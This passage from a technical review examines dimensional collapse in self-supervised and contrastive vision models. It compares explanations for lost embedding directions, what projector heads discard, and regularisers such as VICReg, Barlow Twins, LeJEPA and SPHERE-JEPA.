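$$\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^TW_2W_1X, \qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt} = W_2W_1XW_1^T$$

Each layer's rate of change contains the other layer's weights, so a direction in which both layers have small weights grows slowly in both.

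To turn this into an equation for single directions, Jing and colleagues show that the layers *align*: the directions in which the first layer's output varies become the directions to which the second layer responds. The proof uses the fact that $W_1W_1^T - W_2^TW_2$ stays constant. As the weights grow, this constant difference becomes negligible, and the two products end up with the same eigenvectors. Once the layers have aligned, each singular value of one layer pairs with one of the other. If the two are equal, with common value $s$, then

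$$\frac{ds}{dt} = a s^3, \qquad s(t) = \frac{s_0}{\sqrt{1-2as_0^2t}}$$

where $a$ is the net variance, data minus augmentation, in that direction.

With $a = 0.5$, a singular value that starts at 0.1 reaches 1 at $t = 99$, while one that starts at 0.05 reaches only 0.058, so the ratio between them grows from 2 to about 17. The variance of the embeddings depends on the fourth power of $s$, because the signal passes through two layers and variance is a square. The ratio of the variances in the two directions therefore grows from 16 to about 90,000. In a single layer, both weights would have grown by the same factor, and a variance ratio that started at 16 would have stayed there.

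Differences in the data grow in the same way. If both singular values start at 0.1 but one direction has $a = 0.25$ instead of 0.5, its singular value is only 0.14 when the other reaches 1. A property that varies little in the training data may therefore get very little weight, and an input that is extreme in that property would then be hard to detect.

The formula must fail before $t = 100$, when the larger singular value would become infinite. In practice, $X$ shrinks as the network gets better at matching views, because the weights in both of its sums go to zero as $\alpha_{ii}$ approaches 1. If a few directions are enough to match the views, training can therefore almost stop before the slower directions have grown.

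In simulations with two 16-by-16 layers, the weights aligned as predicted, and the smallest few singular values stayed far below the rest. Adding layers produced more collapsed dimensions, and inserting ReLU, a common nonlinear function, between the layers had little effect. These networks are very small, and the proof requires the weights to grow without limit and their singular values to differ. With ordinary random initialisation, one would expect only groups of similar directions to align. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* criticises the whole account of causes as limited to toy examples.

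### A loss with no collapsed minimum

In *What shapes the loss landscape of self-supervised learning?* (2022), Ziyin, Lubana and colleagues dispute that strong augmentation causes dimensional collapse. They studied the minima of the loss rather than the training dynamics, and concluded that a linear network with plain InfoNCE does not collapse, however strong the augmentation.

The two analyses disagree because they make different assumptions about which inputs contain noise. Let the data have variance $a$ in some direction and the augmentation variance $c$. The difference between two views of the same image has variance $2c$. If every view contains noise, the difference between views of two different images has variance $2a+2c$. While $W$ is still close to zero, the loss weights all pairs about equally, so the noise cancels and the repulsion exceeds the attraction by an amount proportional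 to $a$. In their simulation, Jing and colleagues instead fixed the variance of the differences between images at 1, whatever the strength of the noise. SimCLR augments every view, so Ziyin and colleagues' assumption that every view contains noise is closer to real training.

For normally distributed data and noise, they approximate the loss near $W = 0$. With a single weight $w$ in each direction, it becomes

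$$L(w) = -a w^2 + (a+c)^2 w^4$$

The first term makes $w=0$ unstable, so the weight moves away from zero until the second term stops it, at

$$w^2 = \frac{a}{2(a+c)^2}$$

For $a = 1$, this is 0.5 without noise, 0.08 with a noise variance of 1.5, and about 0.00005 with a noise variance of 100. Training on 32-dimensional random data confirmed that the values shrink this way without reaching zero. Anyone who counts dimensions with a threshold would still call the last value collapsed. In practice, the dispute is therefore about how strong the augmentation has to be to collapse a direction, not whether it suppresses the direction at all.

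Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can also cause exact collapse. It adds a term $\gamma w^2$ to the loss, and any direction with $a \le \gamma$ then collapses even without augmentation. Ziyin and colleagues also analyse a loss that leaves the partner out of the denominator, which makes exact collapse possible once $c$ is at least $N$ times $a$, where $N$ is the dataset size. They attribute this loss to SimCLR, although SimCLR's own formula includes the partner.

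Scaling the embeddings to a fixed length has a larger effect. Because the total is limited, more weight in one direction means less in the others. Ziyin and colleagues model this by requiring the squared length to be 1 on average. Let $r = a/(a+c)$ be the share of the variance in a direction that comes from the data. If $d$ directions survive and their average share is $\bar r$, each of them must satisfy

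$$r > \bar r - \frac{2}{d}$$

Suppose the data has variance 1 in each of 100 directions, and the noise has variance 0.1 in 99 of them and 0.2 in the last. The average $r$ is then 0.91 and the limit is 0.89. The last direction has $r = 0.83$, which is below the limit, so it collapses even though its noise variance is only a fifth of its data variance. In their simulation with normalised embeddings, the weakest directions also collapsed well before the noise was as strong as the data. Adding a constant vector to the output makes the collapse worse, because the network can then reach the required length by giving every input that same vector.

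To test whether this applies to real networks, Ziyin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, including normalisation and weight decay. They split the singular values of the last layer into a larger and a smaller half, rescaled each half separately and plotted the loss. As the augmentation grew stronger, the plots went from showing no collapse to showing dimensional collapse and then complete collapse, much as in the linear model. However, each plot varies only the two scaling factors, so it covers a very small part of the possible weights.

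Ziyin and colleagues do not regard collapse as bad in itself. In one example, their inputs have two features, and only the first determines the label. They modified InfoNCE so that augmentation could cause collapse, then added noise mainly to the second feature. Label predictions improved when that feature disappeared from the embeddings, but losing it could harm a detector that relies on it.

### Too large a learning rate

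Neither analysis accounts for the effects of large training steps. Jing and colleagues assume infinitely small steps, and Ziyin and colleagues don't model the training process, an omission they name as the main limitation of their work. Li, Nguyen and Pimentel-Alarcón (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes*, argue that large steps can themselves cause collapse.

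The gradient of InfoNCE is provably zero whenever all the embeddings, scaled to length 1, lie on a single line through the origin. Training that reaches such a point has no gradient to move it away, even if the point is not a minimum. When all the embeddings are equal, for example, moving those of different images slightly apart while keeping partners together would lower the loss.

One experiment tested how training might lead to collapse by applying gradient descent directly to 50 random points in a 50-dimensional space, without a network and with the temperature $\tau$ set to 0.1. The two embeddings in each positive pair were already identical, so the loss only pushed different points apart. The points spread out at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1, but collapsed onto a line at a rate of 1.

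Each point moves away from a weighted average of the others. If the points are slightly off centre as a group, they all move in roughly the same direction, back towards the centre. A step that is too long takes the whole group past the centre and farther out on the other side. One step multiplies the average position by roughly

$$1 - \frac{2\eta\beta}{\tau}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\beta$ depends on the lengths of the points and the angles between them. If $\beta$ is 1, this factor is 0.8 at a learning rate of 0.01, $-1$ at 0.1 and $-19$ at 1.

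Li, Nguyen and Pimentel-Alarcón give a different formula, in which $\beta$ multiplies the whole expression, and derive from it a range of safe learning rates around $\tau/2$, with both a lower and an upper limit. Their formula seems to contain an algebraic slip. When the points have equal lengths, $\beta$ cannot be negative, so a very small learning rate cannot push the average outwards and there is no lower limit. The argument that large steps overshoot does not depend on the slip.

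The evidence from real networks is weaker. Standard contrastive training on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet lost much of its accuracy at a learning rate of 10. The paper attributes this to collapse but gives no singular values for those runs, and such a high rate can damage training in other ways. The simulation also ended with a single dimension, whereas SimCLR kept about 100 of 128 in the experiment by Jing and colleagues. Overshooting may explain why some training runs fail completely, but it explains SimCLR's partial loss of dimensions less well.

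### Too small a network for the data

Li, Efros and Pathak (2022), in *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning*, studied SimSiam, whose loss has no term pushing embeddings apart and sends gradients through only one branch. A linear probe on its features reached 68.1% accuracy on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 but only 30.0% with a ResNet-18.

They suspected that the smaller network had too little capacity for so much data. To test this, they trained ResNet-18 on between 1% and 100% of ImageNet, always for 500,000 steps. With 1% of the images, there was no collapse. With 5% or more, about 80 of the 512 singular values of the representation fell to roughly zero. Nearest-neighbour accuracy peaked at 5% and then declined, although the loss on new images kept improving. Overfitting does not explain the decline, because the loss was nearly the same on training and new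 images when the network trained on at least 10% of the data.

Extra layers did not help. Networks with 34 and 50 layers of the same narrow type reached only 16.8% and 17.5%, while a 26-layer network with wider layers reached 61.7% with fewer parameters than either. Li, Efros and Pathak suggest that the network can lose more information at each narrow layer. Losing information also makes the prediction task easier, so it can lower SimSiam's loss. Across 22 networks, the loss alone explained 6% of the variation in probe accuracy and a measure of collapse alone explained 21%, but together they explained 95%.

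A small network makes SimSiam prone to collapse, but whether it collapses depends on the training procedure. Training a ResNet-18 with SimSiam on 100 parts of ImageNet, one at a time, and discarding each part before starting the next prevented collapse and raised accuracy to 44.5%, with the same loss and number of steps. A ResNet-18 also did not collapse when trained with BYOL, which predicts the output of a slowly changing copy of the network, or with the contrastive method MoCo-v3.

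*A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) also found that, in a small model, passing the error through only one branch kept the embeddings of different classes apart, while passing it through both merged them. But even when the error passed through only one branch, some eigenvalues could end up near zero.

### Where the predictions differ

The explanations make different predictions about which directions disappear and what would bring them back.

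| Explanation | Directions lost | What should restore them |
|---|---|---|
| Strong augmentation | Those in which views of one image differ more than images do | Weaker augmentation |
| Slow growth across layers | Those with small initial weights or little variation in the data | Fewer layers |
| Shape of the loss | Those with little variation in the data, or more noise than the others | Less weight decay, or no normalisation |
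| Large learning rate | All but one | Smaller steps |
| Small network (SimSiam) | Not specified | Wider layers, or less data at a time |

Two of these explanations are compatible. Ziyin and colleagues find that collapsed states of plain InfoNCE are saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss decreases in some directions. Training can spend a long time near such a point and still leave it eventually. This is consistent with the slow growth across layers that Jing and colleagues describe, because their analysis covers how fast directions grow, while the saddle-point analysis covers where they end up. Longer training could help with directions that grow slowly, provided that some gradient remains, but not with those that weight decay or normalisation has removed.

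The slow-growth explanation also predicts that, in the two-layer example, the output variance of the layer below the embedding differs by a factor of about 300 between the two directions, compared with 90,000 in the embedding. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* reports singular values for ResNets trained with the loss applied directly to the encoder's output. The last layer had clearly collapsed, while the layer before it had almost the same singular values as in networks with a projector. This counts against alignment between neighbouring layers as the main cause, although nonlinear layers need not behave like the linear ones in the theory. The same paper lists three ways an output direction can lose variance, more than one of which can apply at once: the last layer's weights may shrink, they may depend on combinations that the layer below barely produces,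 or the two layers together may pass on only input directions with little variance.

We cannot tell from the original SimCLR result which explanation is right, because that run combined strong augmentation, many layers, normalised embeddings and a learning rate of 4.8. The capacity explanation is the least likely to apply, since the run used a ResNet-50 with a contrastive loss. Separating the others would require changing these ingredients one at a time and recording which directions disappear. The cause matters for detection. A designer can choose a different augmentation if strong augmentation is responsible, but if slow growth is responsible, the embeddings may unintentionally lose properties that rarely vary in the training data.

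## What does the projector discard, and what is left in the encoder?

Jing and colleagues counted SimCLR's collapsed directions in the embedding, but users keep the representation, which may still vary in directions that the embedding has lost. The projector computes the embedding from the representation alone, so the embedding cannot contain information about the input that the representation lacks. A flexible enough classifier can recover from the representation any property that a classifier can recover from the embedding, so how much a network seems to have lost depends on which layer is measured.

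In SimCLR, a linear probe was more than 10 percentage points more accurate on the encoder's output (the representation) than on the projector's output (the embedding). Chen and colleagues suspected that the loss caused this gap, because it trains the projector to remove whatever the augmentation changes, such as colour or orientation. The encoder can keep that information as long as the projector removes it.

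### Predicting the augmentation

To test this, Chen and colleagues trained small classifiers on either the representation or the embedding to recognise how an image had been altered. Both had 2,048 dimensions in this test, so the embedding could not lose information just by being smaller. For the last three rows of the table, they also added the alteration being classified to the pretraining augmentation.

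| Alteration to recognise | Guessing | From the representation | From the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Rotation by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Original or with added noise | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or reduced to edges | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

A classifier could recover almost nothing about rotation from the embedding, and little about noise. It could still recognise grey views, even though SimCLR turns a fifth of the views grey during training, so training doesn't always achieve the invariance that the loss rewards. The representation is incomplete too, since the classifier identified the rotation from it only about two thirds of the time, although most photographs have an obvious right way up.

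A linear probe can overstate how much information the projector removes. In *The Geometry of Projection Heads*, Chaudhry (2026) trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10, then trained probes to predict the ten classes. A linear probe reached 52.3% accuracy before the projector and 37.6% after it, while a probe with a hidden layer reached 55.5% and 43.6%. The hidden layer's advantage grew from 3.2 to 6.0 points, so part of the linear probe's drop in accuracy came from information that the projector had kept but rearranged so that a linear probe couldn't use it.

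### Cutting at other layers

In *Guillotine Regularization*, Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) named the practice of cutting off a network's last layers after training and studied where to cut. For self-supervised methods with a ResNet-50 and a three-layer projector, removing the projector raised ImageNet probe accuracy by up to about 30 points.

They also trained SimCLR on computer-generated scenes in which an object's rotation, the floor's colour, and a spotlight's colour and position varied independently. Linear regressions predicted these factors best from layers before the projector. The object's rotation was easiest to predict from the fourth and last block of the encoder, but the spotlight's colour was easiest to predict from the third, so the last block had already made that colour harder to predict.

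The information the projector discards depends on how the training pairs are chosen. When Bordes and colleagues paired different images of the same class instead of two views of one image, the projector's output became better than the encoder's output for classifying ImageNet. They also trained an image generator to produce pictures from the features of a single layer. Pictures generated from the last projector layers showed a golden retriever's breed when the encoder and projector were trained on same-class pairs, but not when they were trained on two views of one image.

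Taking features from an earlier layer does not always help. The SimCLR encoder's output was best for ImageNet classes, but the first projector layer was better for satellite photographs and simple rendered shapes. In a network trained with labels, the average error on artificially corrupted photographs was 59.0% at the last projector layer, 58.0% at the first and 63.3% at the encoder's output. In another network, trained with labels on 250 ImageNet classes, all the layers near the output worked about equally well for classifying new images of those classes. For classes not used in training, the layers differed widely, and the last one was not the best.

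### Training without a projector

If the projector absorbs the effects of the loss, removing it before training should expose the encoder to them. Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs with different projectors and measured the accuracy of a linear probe on the representation.

| Projector during training | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two layers, nonlinear | 66.5% |
| One linear layer | 61.1% |
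| One linear layer, diagonal | 60.2% |
| One linear layer, orthogonal | 52.2% |
| None | 51.5% |
| None, loss on some coordinates only (DirectCLR) | 62.7% |

Without a projector, the representation itself suffered dimensional collapse. With one, it kept many more directions.

Jing and colleagues' theory predicts that neighbouring layers align, and they use this to explain the results for linear projectors. An orthogonal projector can only rotate the representation, which the encoder's last layer can already learn to do, so it should add almost nothing. It added 0.7 points. A diagonal projector only rescales coordinates, and it did nearly as well as an unrestricted linear one. The theory also predicts that training gives the projector a low rank, which fits Chen and colleagues' earlier finding that a trained linear projector had few large eigenvalues.

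The simplest projector that is both diagonal and low-rank copies some coordinates and drops the others. DirectCLR uses this projector, which needs no training. It takes the first $d_0$ of the representation's 2,048 coordinates, scales this shorter vector to length 1 and applies InfoNCE to it. The loss does not include the remaining coordinates, but the user keeps all 2,048.

One might expect the ignored coordinates to contain only noise. They don't, because the last block of a ResNet adds a correction to its input. Leaving out a final nonlinear step, its output is

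$$r = u + F(u)$$

where $u$ is the block's input, also with 2,048 coordinates, and $F$ is a small nonlinear network. Suppose there were only two coordinates and the loss used only the first, $r_1 = u_1 + F_1(u_1,u_2)$. This depends on $u_2$ through $F_1$, so training also changes the earlier layers that compute $u_2$. The addition then copies $u_2$ into $r_2$, which the loss doesn't use and therefore doesn't push towards invariance.

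A linear probe on the first $d_0$ coordinates alone reached 47.9% accuracy, compared with 62.7% for the whole vector, so almost 15 points depended on coordinates outside the loss. Accuracy fell to 43.0% when Jing and colleagues drew a new random selection of coordinates at every training step instead of keeping the selection fixed.

DirectCLR still has a nonlinear projector in effect, since the last block of the encoder acts as one. Jing and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their theory cannot fully explain why a nonlinear projector protects the representation from collapse.

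### Regularising every layer or only the last

A more direct remedy is to stop the weights from shrinking any direction. Saheb Pasand, Moravej and colleagues (2024), in *WERank*, add a penalty for every layer of the network:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}} = \sum_l \alpha_l\, \| W_l^T W_l - I \|_F$$

Here $W_l$ is the weight matrix of layer $l$, $\alpha_l$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero when all the singular values of $W_l$ are 1.

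In simulations with two linear layers, WERank kept singular values from staying small, even when the training loss was VICReg, which already decorrelates the output. It helped less as the augmentation grew stronger. This makes sense if strong augmentation and slow growth in the weights both cause collapse, because the penalty counteracts only the slow growth. The main tests used a version of BYOL adapted to networks of linked items, such as scientific papers. Accuracy on the four smaller datasets rose by 0.1 to 1.0 points, less than the standard deviation in each case.

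*On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* argues that regularising the layer directly under the loss is enough. Without a projector, the encoder's last layer collapses while the layer before it barely changes. When there is a projector, the small singular values are in its last layer instead. On this account, the encoder's last layer serves as the projector when there isn't a separate one.

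The supporting argument treats the last layer as linear, $h = Wx$. If the input $x$ has covariance $\Sigma$, with smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$, then the variance of the output along a direction $p$ of length 1 is

$$p^T W \Sigma W^T p \;\ge\; \lambda_{\min}\, \|W^T p\|^2$$

When the input varies in every direction, $\lambda_{\min}$ is positive, and the output can lose a direction completely only if $W^T p = 0$. Penalizing $\|WW^T - I\|^2$ in this one layer keeps $\|W^T p\|$ close to 1. The table compares the two penalties by nearest-neighbour accuracy. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

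| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 86.1% | 56.3% | – |
| with WERank | 86.5% | 56.8% | – |
| with last-layer penalty | 86.3% | 57.5% | – |
| SimCLR without projector | 84.5% | 52.8% | 45.8% |
| with WERank | 84.9% | 52.6% | 44.7% |
| with last-layer penalty | 85.1% | 53.1% | 46.8% |

The last-layer penalty beat WERank everywhere except on CIFAR-10 with a projector. The differences are small, and the tables don't include the spread over repeated runs. If shrunken weights in the last layer were the main reason that networks without a projector do worse, the penalty should have closed most of the gap. It closed 0.6 of 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and only 0.3 of 3.5 on CIFAR-100, so the projector must also help the encoder in some other way.

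*Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (2025) attributes the projector's benefit to the information it filters out. To test whether a bottleneck alone would help, *On the Role of the Projector* fixed 312 of the encoder's 512 outputs at zero and trained without a projector. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 52.8% to 49.4%. The bottleneck account could still be right, because the zeros narrow the representation itself, whereas a projector narrows only what comes after it.

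The linear argument also guarantees little when the variances of the last layer's input are very unequal, as the paper notes they are. If the smallest is 0.0001, an orthogonal last layer guarantees only that the output variance is at least 0.0001, which might still count as collapse. The theory leaves out nonlinear functions, batch normalisation and the additions between blocks, although DirectCLR depends on those additions. The experiments cover only contrastive losses and convolutional networks, so they don't show whether the last layer matters as much in a JEPA or a vision transformer.

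### Distances before and after the projector

A detector that measures distances in the embedding can miss the properties that the augmentation changed. Suppose a slight rotation of an image moves its representation by a small vector $v$. The embedding then moves by approximately $Jv$, where $J$ is the matrix of the projector's derivatives. If the projector is invariant to rotation, $Jv = 0$, and the lower bi-Lipschitz bound fails in that direction. Chaudhry proves that this happens wherever a smooth projector is perfectly invariant to a continuous alteration.

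Real projectors are only partly invariant. Chaudhry rotated images by various angles and found that the variance among copies of the same image was about 22 times smaller after the projector than before it. Most of this reduction is a change of scale. The average distance between copies fell from 0.211 to 0.044, but the distance between classes also fell, from 0.432 to 0.111. The distance between copies therefore fell only from 49% to 40% of the distance between classes. A detector that sets its threshold from distances between training inputs would be affected only by this relative change.

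The projector can also change which inputs are neighbours. Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026), in *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*, estimate that two random crops of an ImageNet photograph show different kinds of object about 15% of the time. Training then brings together the features of objects that tend to appear together, such as food and forks. To measure this, they cut objects out of their backgrounds and compared how similar the objects' features were with how often such objects share a photograph. For DINO, a joint-embedding method without repulsion, the rank correlation was 0.09 at the encoder's output, 0.33 in the middle of the projector and 0.14 at its last linear layer. The middle layer contains no more information about the input than the encoder's output, but its distances reflect context more strongly. A detector that uses these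 distances might therefore treat an unfamiliar kitchen tool as familiar because its features are similar to those of other things found in kitchens.

These results favour measuring distance in the encoder, and perhaps in its intermediate layers, which may hold factors that the encoder's output has dropped. But a probe can read a factor that barely changes the distance, because it can amplify a faint direction and ignore the rest. In the earlier example, training colours ran from 0 to 1 and the strange circle had colour 10. Suppose an intermediate layer encodes colour at its original scale, along with 100 other independent properties that each have a variance of 1. Two ordinary inputs are then typically about 14 units apart, and the strange circle is about 17 units from a typical training input. A probe can easily read the colour from this layer, but the colour adds only about 3 units to the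 distance.

The best layer also depends on the factor, as the spotlight and rotated-object examples showed. This is one reason to combine scores from several layers.

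## Can a training objective force the embedding to use all its dimensions?

WERank and the last-layer penalty constrain the network's weights to prevent dimensional collapse. A more direct approach is to constrain the embeddings themselves. Objectives that do this can rule out a fully collapsed embedding, but they are less effective at making it use all its directions equally, and none of them controls what information those directions carry.

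### Conditions on the covariance matrix

*Whitening* is a linear transformation that gives a batch of vectors the identity matrix as its covariance. W-MSE, a method from 2021, whitens the embeddings and then minimises the squared distance between the whitened embeddings of two views. For embeddings with mean $\bar z$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the whitened versions are

$$\hat z_i = \Sigma^{-1/2}(z_i - \bar z)$$

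This calculation needs an invertible $\Sigma$, so every direction must have nonzero variance. But the result has identity covariance no matter how unequal the variances in $\Sigma$ are. Weng, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Investigation into Whitening Loss for Self-supervised Learning* that losses of this kind therefore require the embedding only to have full rank, not to be white.

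Barlow Twins rescales each embedding dimension to mean 0 and variance 1. It then computes the correlation $R_{ij}$ between dimension $i$ in one view and dimension $j$ in the other, and minimises

$$\sum_i (1-R_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_{i\neq j} R_{ij}^2$$

The first sum is small when the two views agree, and the second is small when different dimensions are uncorrelated.

VICReg has an alignment term and two further terms computed from the covariance matrix $C$ of the embeddings. Terver, Balestriero and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, give them as

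$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{var}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_j \max\big(0,\, 1-\sqrt{C_{jj}+\epsilon}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cov}} = \frac{1}{d(d-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The variance term penalises any coordinate whose standard deviation is below 1, and the covariance term penalises coordinates that vary together.

The table shows these penalties for four two-dimensional covariance matrices. We assume the two views agree exactly, so $R$ is the ordinary correlation matrix.

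| Covariance matrix | Its eigenvalues | Whitening | Barlow Twins, second sum | VICReg variance | VICReg covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 2, 0 | Impossible | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| $\begin{pmatrix}1&0.6\\0.6&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 1.6, 0.4 | Possible | 0.72 | 0 | 0.36 |
| $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.01\end{pmatrix}$ | 1, 0.01 | Possible | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| $\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 4, 1 | Possible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

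The first matrix comes from the earlier embeddings at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. VICReg's variance term is zero for these embeddings, so it needs the covariance term too. Barlow Twins does not penalise the direction with almost no variance in the third matrix, because it rescales the coordinates first. No method penalises the unequal variances in the last matrix, although VICReg's alignment term tends to shrink large variances, because shrinking the embeddings brings the views closer together.

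Embeddings with an identity covariance matrix can still leave most of the space empty, much like the axis points that score perfectly under $\mathcal{W}_2$. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) gives the example of points in a plane that lie on two lines forming an X. The LeJEPA method therefore constrains the whole distribution of the embeddings.

### The argument for a Gaussian

Balestriero and LeCun ask which distribution of features would suit a probe best when the task isn't known in advance. They compare distributions with the same total variance.

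Their first argument concerns a linear probe trained with a penalty on large weights. With a penalty of strength $\kappa$, the probe recovers a share $v/(v+\kappa)$ of the labels' dependence on a direction with variance $v$. If $\kappa = 0.1$ and two directions each have variance 1, the probe recovers 91% in both. If the variances are 1.9 and 0.1, it recovers 95% in the first direction and only 50% in the second. Equal variances are better for a task that depends on the second direction, but slightly worse for one that depends on the first. The result concerns the worst case over all tasks.

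The paper's second argument concerns how much the weights of an unpenalised linear probe vary from one training set to another. The total variance of the weights is proportional to the sum of $1/v$, which is 2 for the equal variances and 10.5 for the unequal ones. The larger total does not make the predictions less stable, because an unpenalised linear probe makes the same predictions after any invertible rescaling of the features. The less stable weights multiply coordinates that vary less, so the two effects cancel.

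Neither argument requires the distribution to be Gaussian. That comes from a third, about a probe that averages the labels of all training points within a fixed radius $r$. If the density is higher on one side of a point, more of its neighbours come from that side and bias the average. For a small radius in $K$ dimensions, the average squared bias is approximately

$$\frac{r^4}{(K+2)^2}\,\tau^2 J(p)$$

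where $\tau^2$ depends on how steeply the labels change and $J(p)$, the Fisher information, is the average squared slope of the logarithm of the density $p$. For a given total variance, the isotropic Gaussian has the lowest $J(p)$. Balestriero and LeCun reach the same conclusion for kernel probes, which give nearer points more weight.

### Testing random projections

Comparing two distributions directly is expensive in hundreds of dimensions. LeJEPA's regulariser, SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation), projects the embeddings onto random directions and compares each set of projections with a one-dimensional standard Gaussian. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, a distribution whose projections match in every direction is the isotropic Gaussian. For projections $x_1,\dots,x_N$, the penalty is the Epps–Pulley statistic:

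$$T = N\int \Big|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} e^{itx_j} - e^{-t^2/2}\Big|^2 w(t)\,dt$$

The average inside the bars is the empirical characteristic function, which describes the distribution of the projections at each frequency $t$. The term $e^{-t^2/2}$ is the characteristic function of a standard Gaussian, and $w(t)$ gives high frequencies less weight. If a direction has collapsed, all projections onto it are 0 and the average is 1 at every $t$. A standard Gaussian would give 0.61 at $t=1$ and 0.14 at $t=2$, so the penalty is large.

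A simpler test could check only the mean and standard deviation of the projections. With enough directions, this would make the mean zero and the covariance the identity, much as VICReg does, but it would still allow the X. SIGReg does not allow the X, and its gradients stay bounded. It also draws new directions at every training step, so a few per step can cover the space over time. In an experiment with 512 dimensions, two of which formed an X, 16 directions per step were enough to spread the X out.

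*KerJEPA* (Zimmermann, Wiltzer and colleagues) shows that SIGReg approximates a known kernel-based distance between distributions, and introduces variants with other kernels and target distributions. LeJEPA's loss is $(1-\lambda)$ times the squared distance between the views' embeddings plus $\lambda$ times SIGReg. LeJEPA doesn't need a slowly changing teacher network or a blocked gradient in one branch.

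### What LeJEPA achieved

A linear probe on ViT-H, a very large vision transformer, reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet. Balestriero and LeCun also trained about 50 architectures on ten ImageNet classes, and all reached between 91.5% and 95% accuracy. Networks pretrained on just 11,000 galaxy images classified galaxies better than large networks pretrained on natural photographs. The training loss had a rank correlation of about 85% with probe accuracy, but Kakati found that the loss can keep falling while a LeJEPA encoder gets worse.

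LeJEPA had mixed results against I-JEPA on other datasets, although Balestriero and LeCun write that it consistently does better. Averaged over eight datasets with all the labels, a LeJEPA network scored 79.5%, I-JEPA 78.5%, and an improved I-JEPA 80.7%. With one label per class, LeJEPA scored 29.6%, I-JEPA 30.2%, and the improved I-JEPA 32.1%. The LeJEPA network had half as many parameters and trained for a third as many epochs.

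SIGReg has only one weight to tune, but its results depend strongly on that weight. On CIFAR-10, Terver and colleagues got 90.9% accuracy with a weight of 10 and 27.2% with a weight of 0.1. Across the settings they tried, SIGReg averaged 89.2% and VICReg averaged 84.9%. The two methods' best results were much closer, at 91.0% and 90.1%.

### A sphere instead of a Gaussian

In *SPHERE-JEPA*, Nicollier, Dunitz and colleagues (2026) also look for the distribution with the lowest worst-case bias, but they include distributions on curved surfaces. They study a penalised linear probe, a nearest-neighbour probe and a kernel probe, each with its own set of possible labels. Among the distributions they consider, the uniform distribution on a sphere minimises the worst-case bias for all three probes. For the nearest-neighbour probe, the bias of a Gaussian has no upper limit as the dataset grows.

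This analysis defines neighbours differently from Balestriero and LeCun's, which it seems to contradict. Their LeJEPA argument uses a fixed radius, while Nicollier and colleagues use a fixed number of neighbours, so the radius must grow where the data are sparse. The two analyses also allow different labels.

In high dimensions, a Gaussian target is similar to a uniform distribution on a sphere. A standard Gaussian vector with 256 dimensions has a length of about 16, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7, so nearly all these vectors lie close to a sphere. SPHERE-JEPA scales every embedding to length 1 and compares random one-dimensional projections of the embeddings with those of a uniform distribution on the sphere, which have density proportional to $(1-t^2)^{(d-3)/2}$. The uniformity loss and T-REGS also encourage an even spread, but use distances between embeddings.

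| Training data and network | LeJEPA, linear | SPHERE-JEPA, linear | LeJEPA, neighbours | SPHERE-JEPA, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 59.2% | 61.0% | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| ImageNet-100, ViT-Tiny | 70.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% | 69.0% |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 | 72.5% | 71.2% | 67.6% | 65.7% |
| Galaxies, ResNet-50 | 75.0% | 72.1% | 70.6% | 68.7% |

SPHERE-JEPA did better with transformers and worse with ResNets, a difference the theory doesn't predict. On ImageNet it had no advantage with the nearest-neighbour probe, even though the theoretical case against the Gaussian is strongest for that probe. It improved retrieval of matching textures, raising mean average precision on the encoder's output from 85.5% to 91.8%.

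The ImageNet comparison used one run of each method, and the LeJEPA baseline performed poorly. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) trained a similar transformer with LeJEPA for the same 100 epochs and got 72.1%. The 1.8-point gain over the baseline might disappear with better training settings.

### Maximising entropy

Kappiyath, Sreelatha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Collapse Prevention with Score-Based Entropy Maximization*, don't compare the embeddings with a fixed distribution. Their method, EBReg, minimises

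$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}} - \gamma\, H(h + \sigma\epsilon)$$

where $h$ is an embedding, $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $H$ is the entropy, which is higher for more spread-out distributions. The noise ensures that the entropy is well defined even if the embeddings lie in a subspace.

Calculating the entropy would require the density of the embeddings, but training needs only the *score*, which is the gradient of the log-density and points towards denser regions. A small network learns the score by predicting the noise added to the embeddings. The encoder then moves the embeddings in the opposite direction, towards emptier regions.

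Entropy could grow indefinitely if the embeddings became longer, so EBReg has to limit their scale. The isotropic Gaussian has the highest entropy when the mean is zero and the total variance is fixed, and the uniform distribution on the sphere has the highest entropy when every embedding has the same fixed length. On this view, LeJEPA and SPHERE-JEPA differ mainly in how they limit scale.

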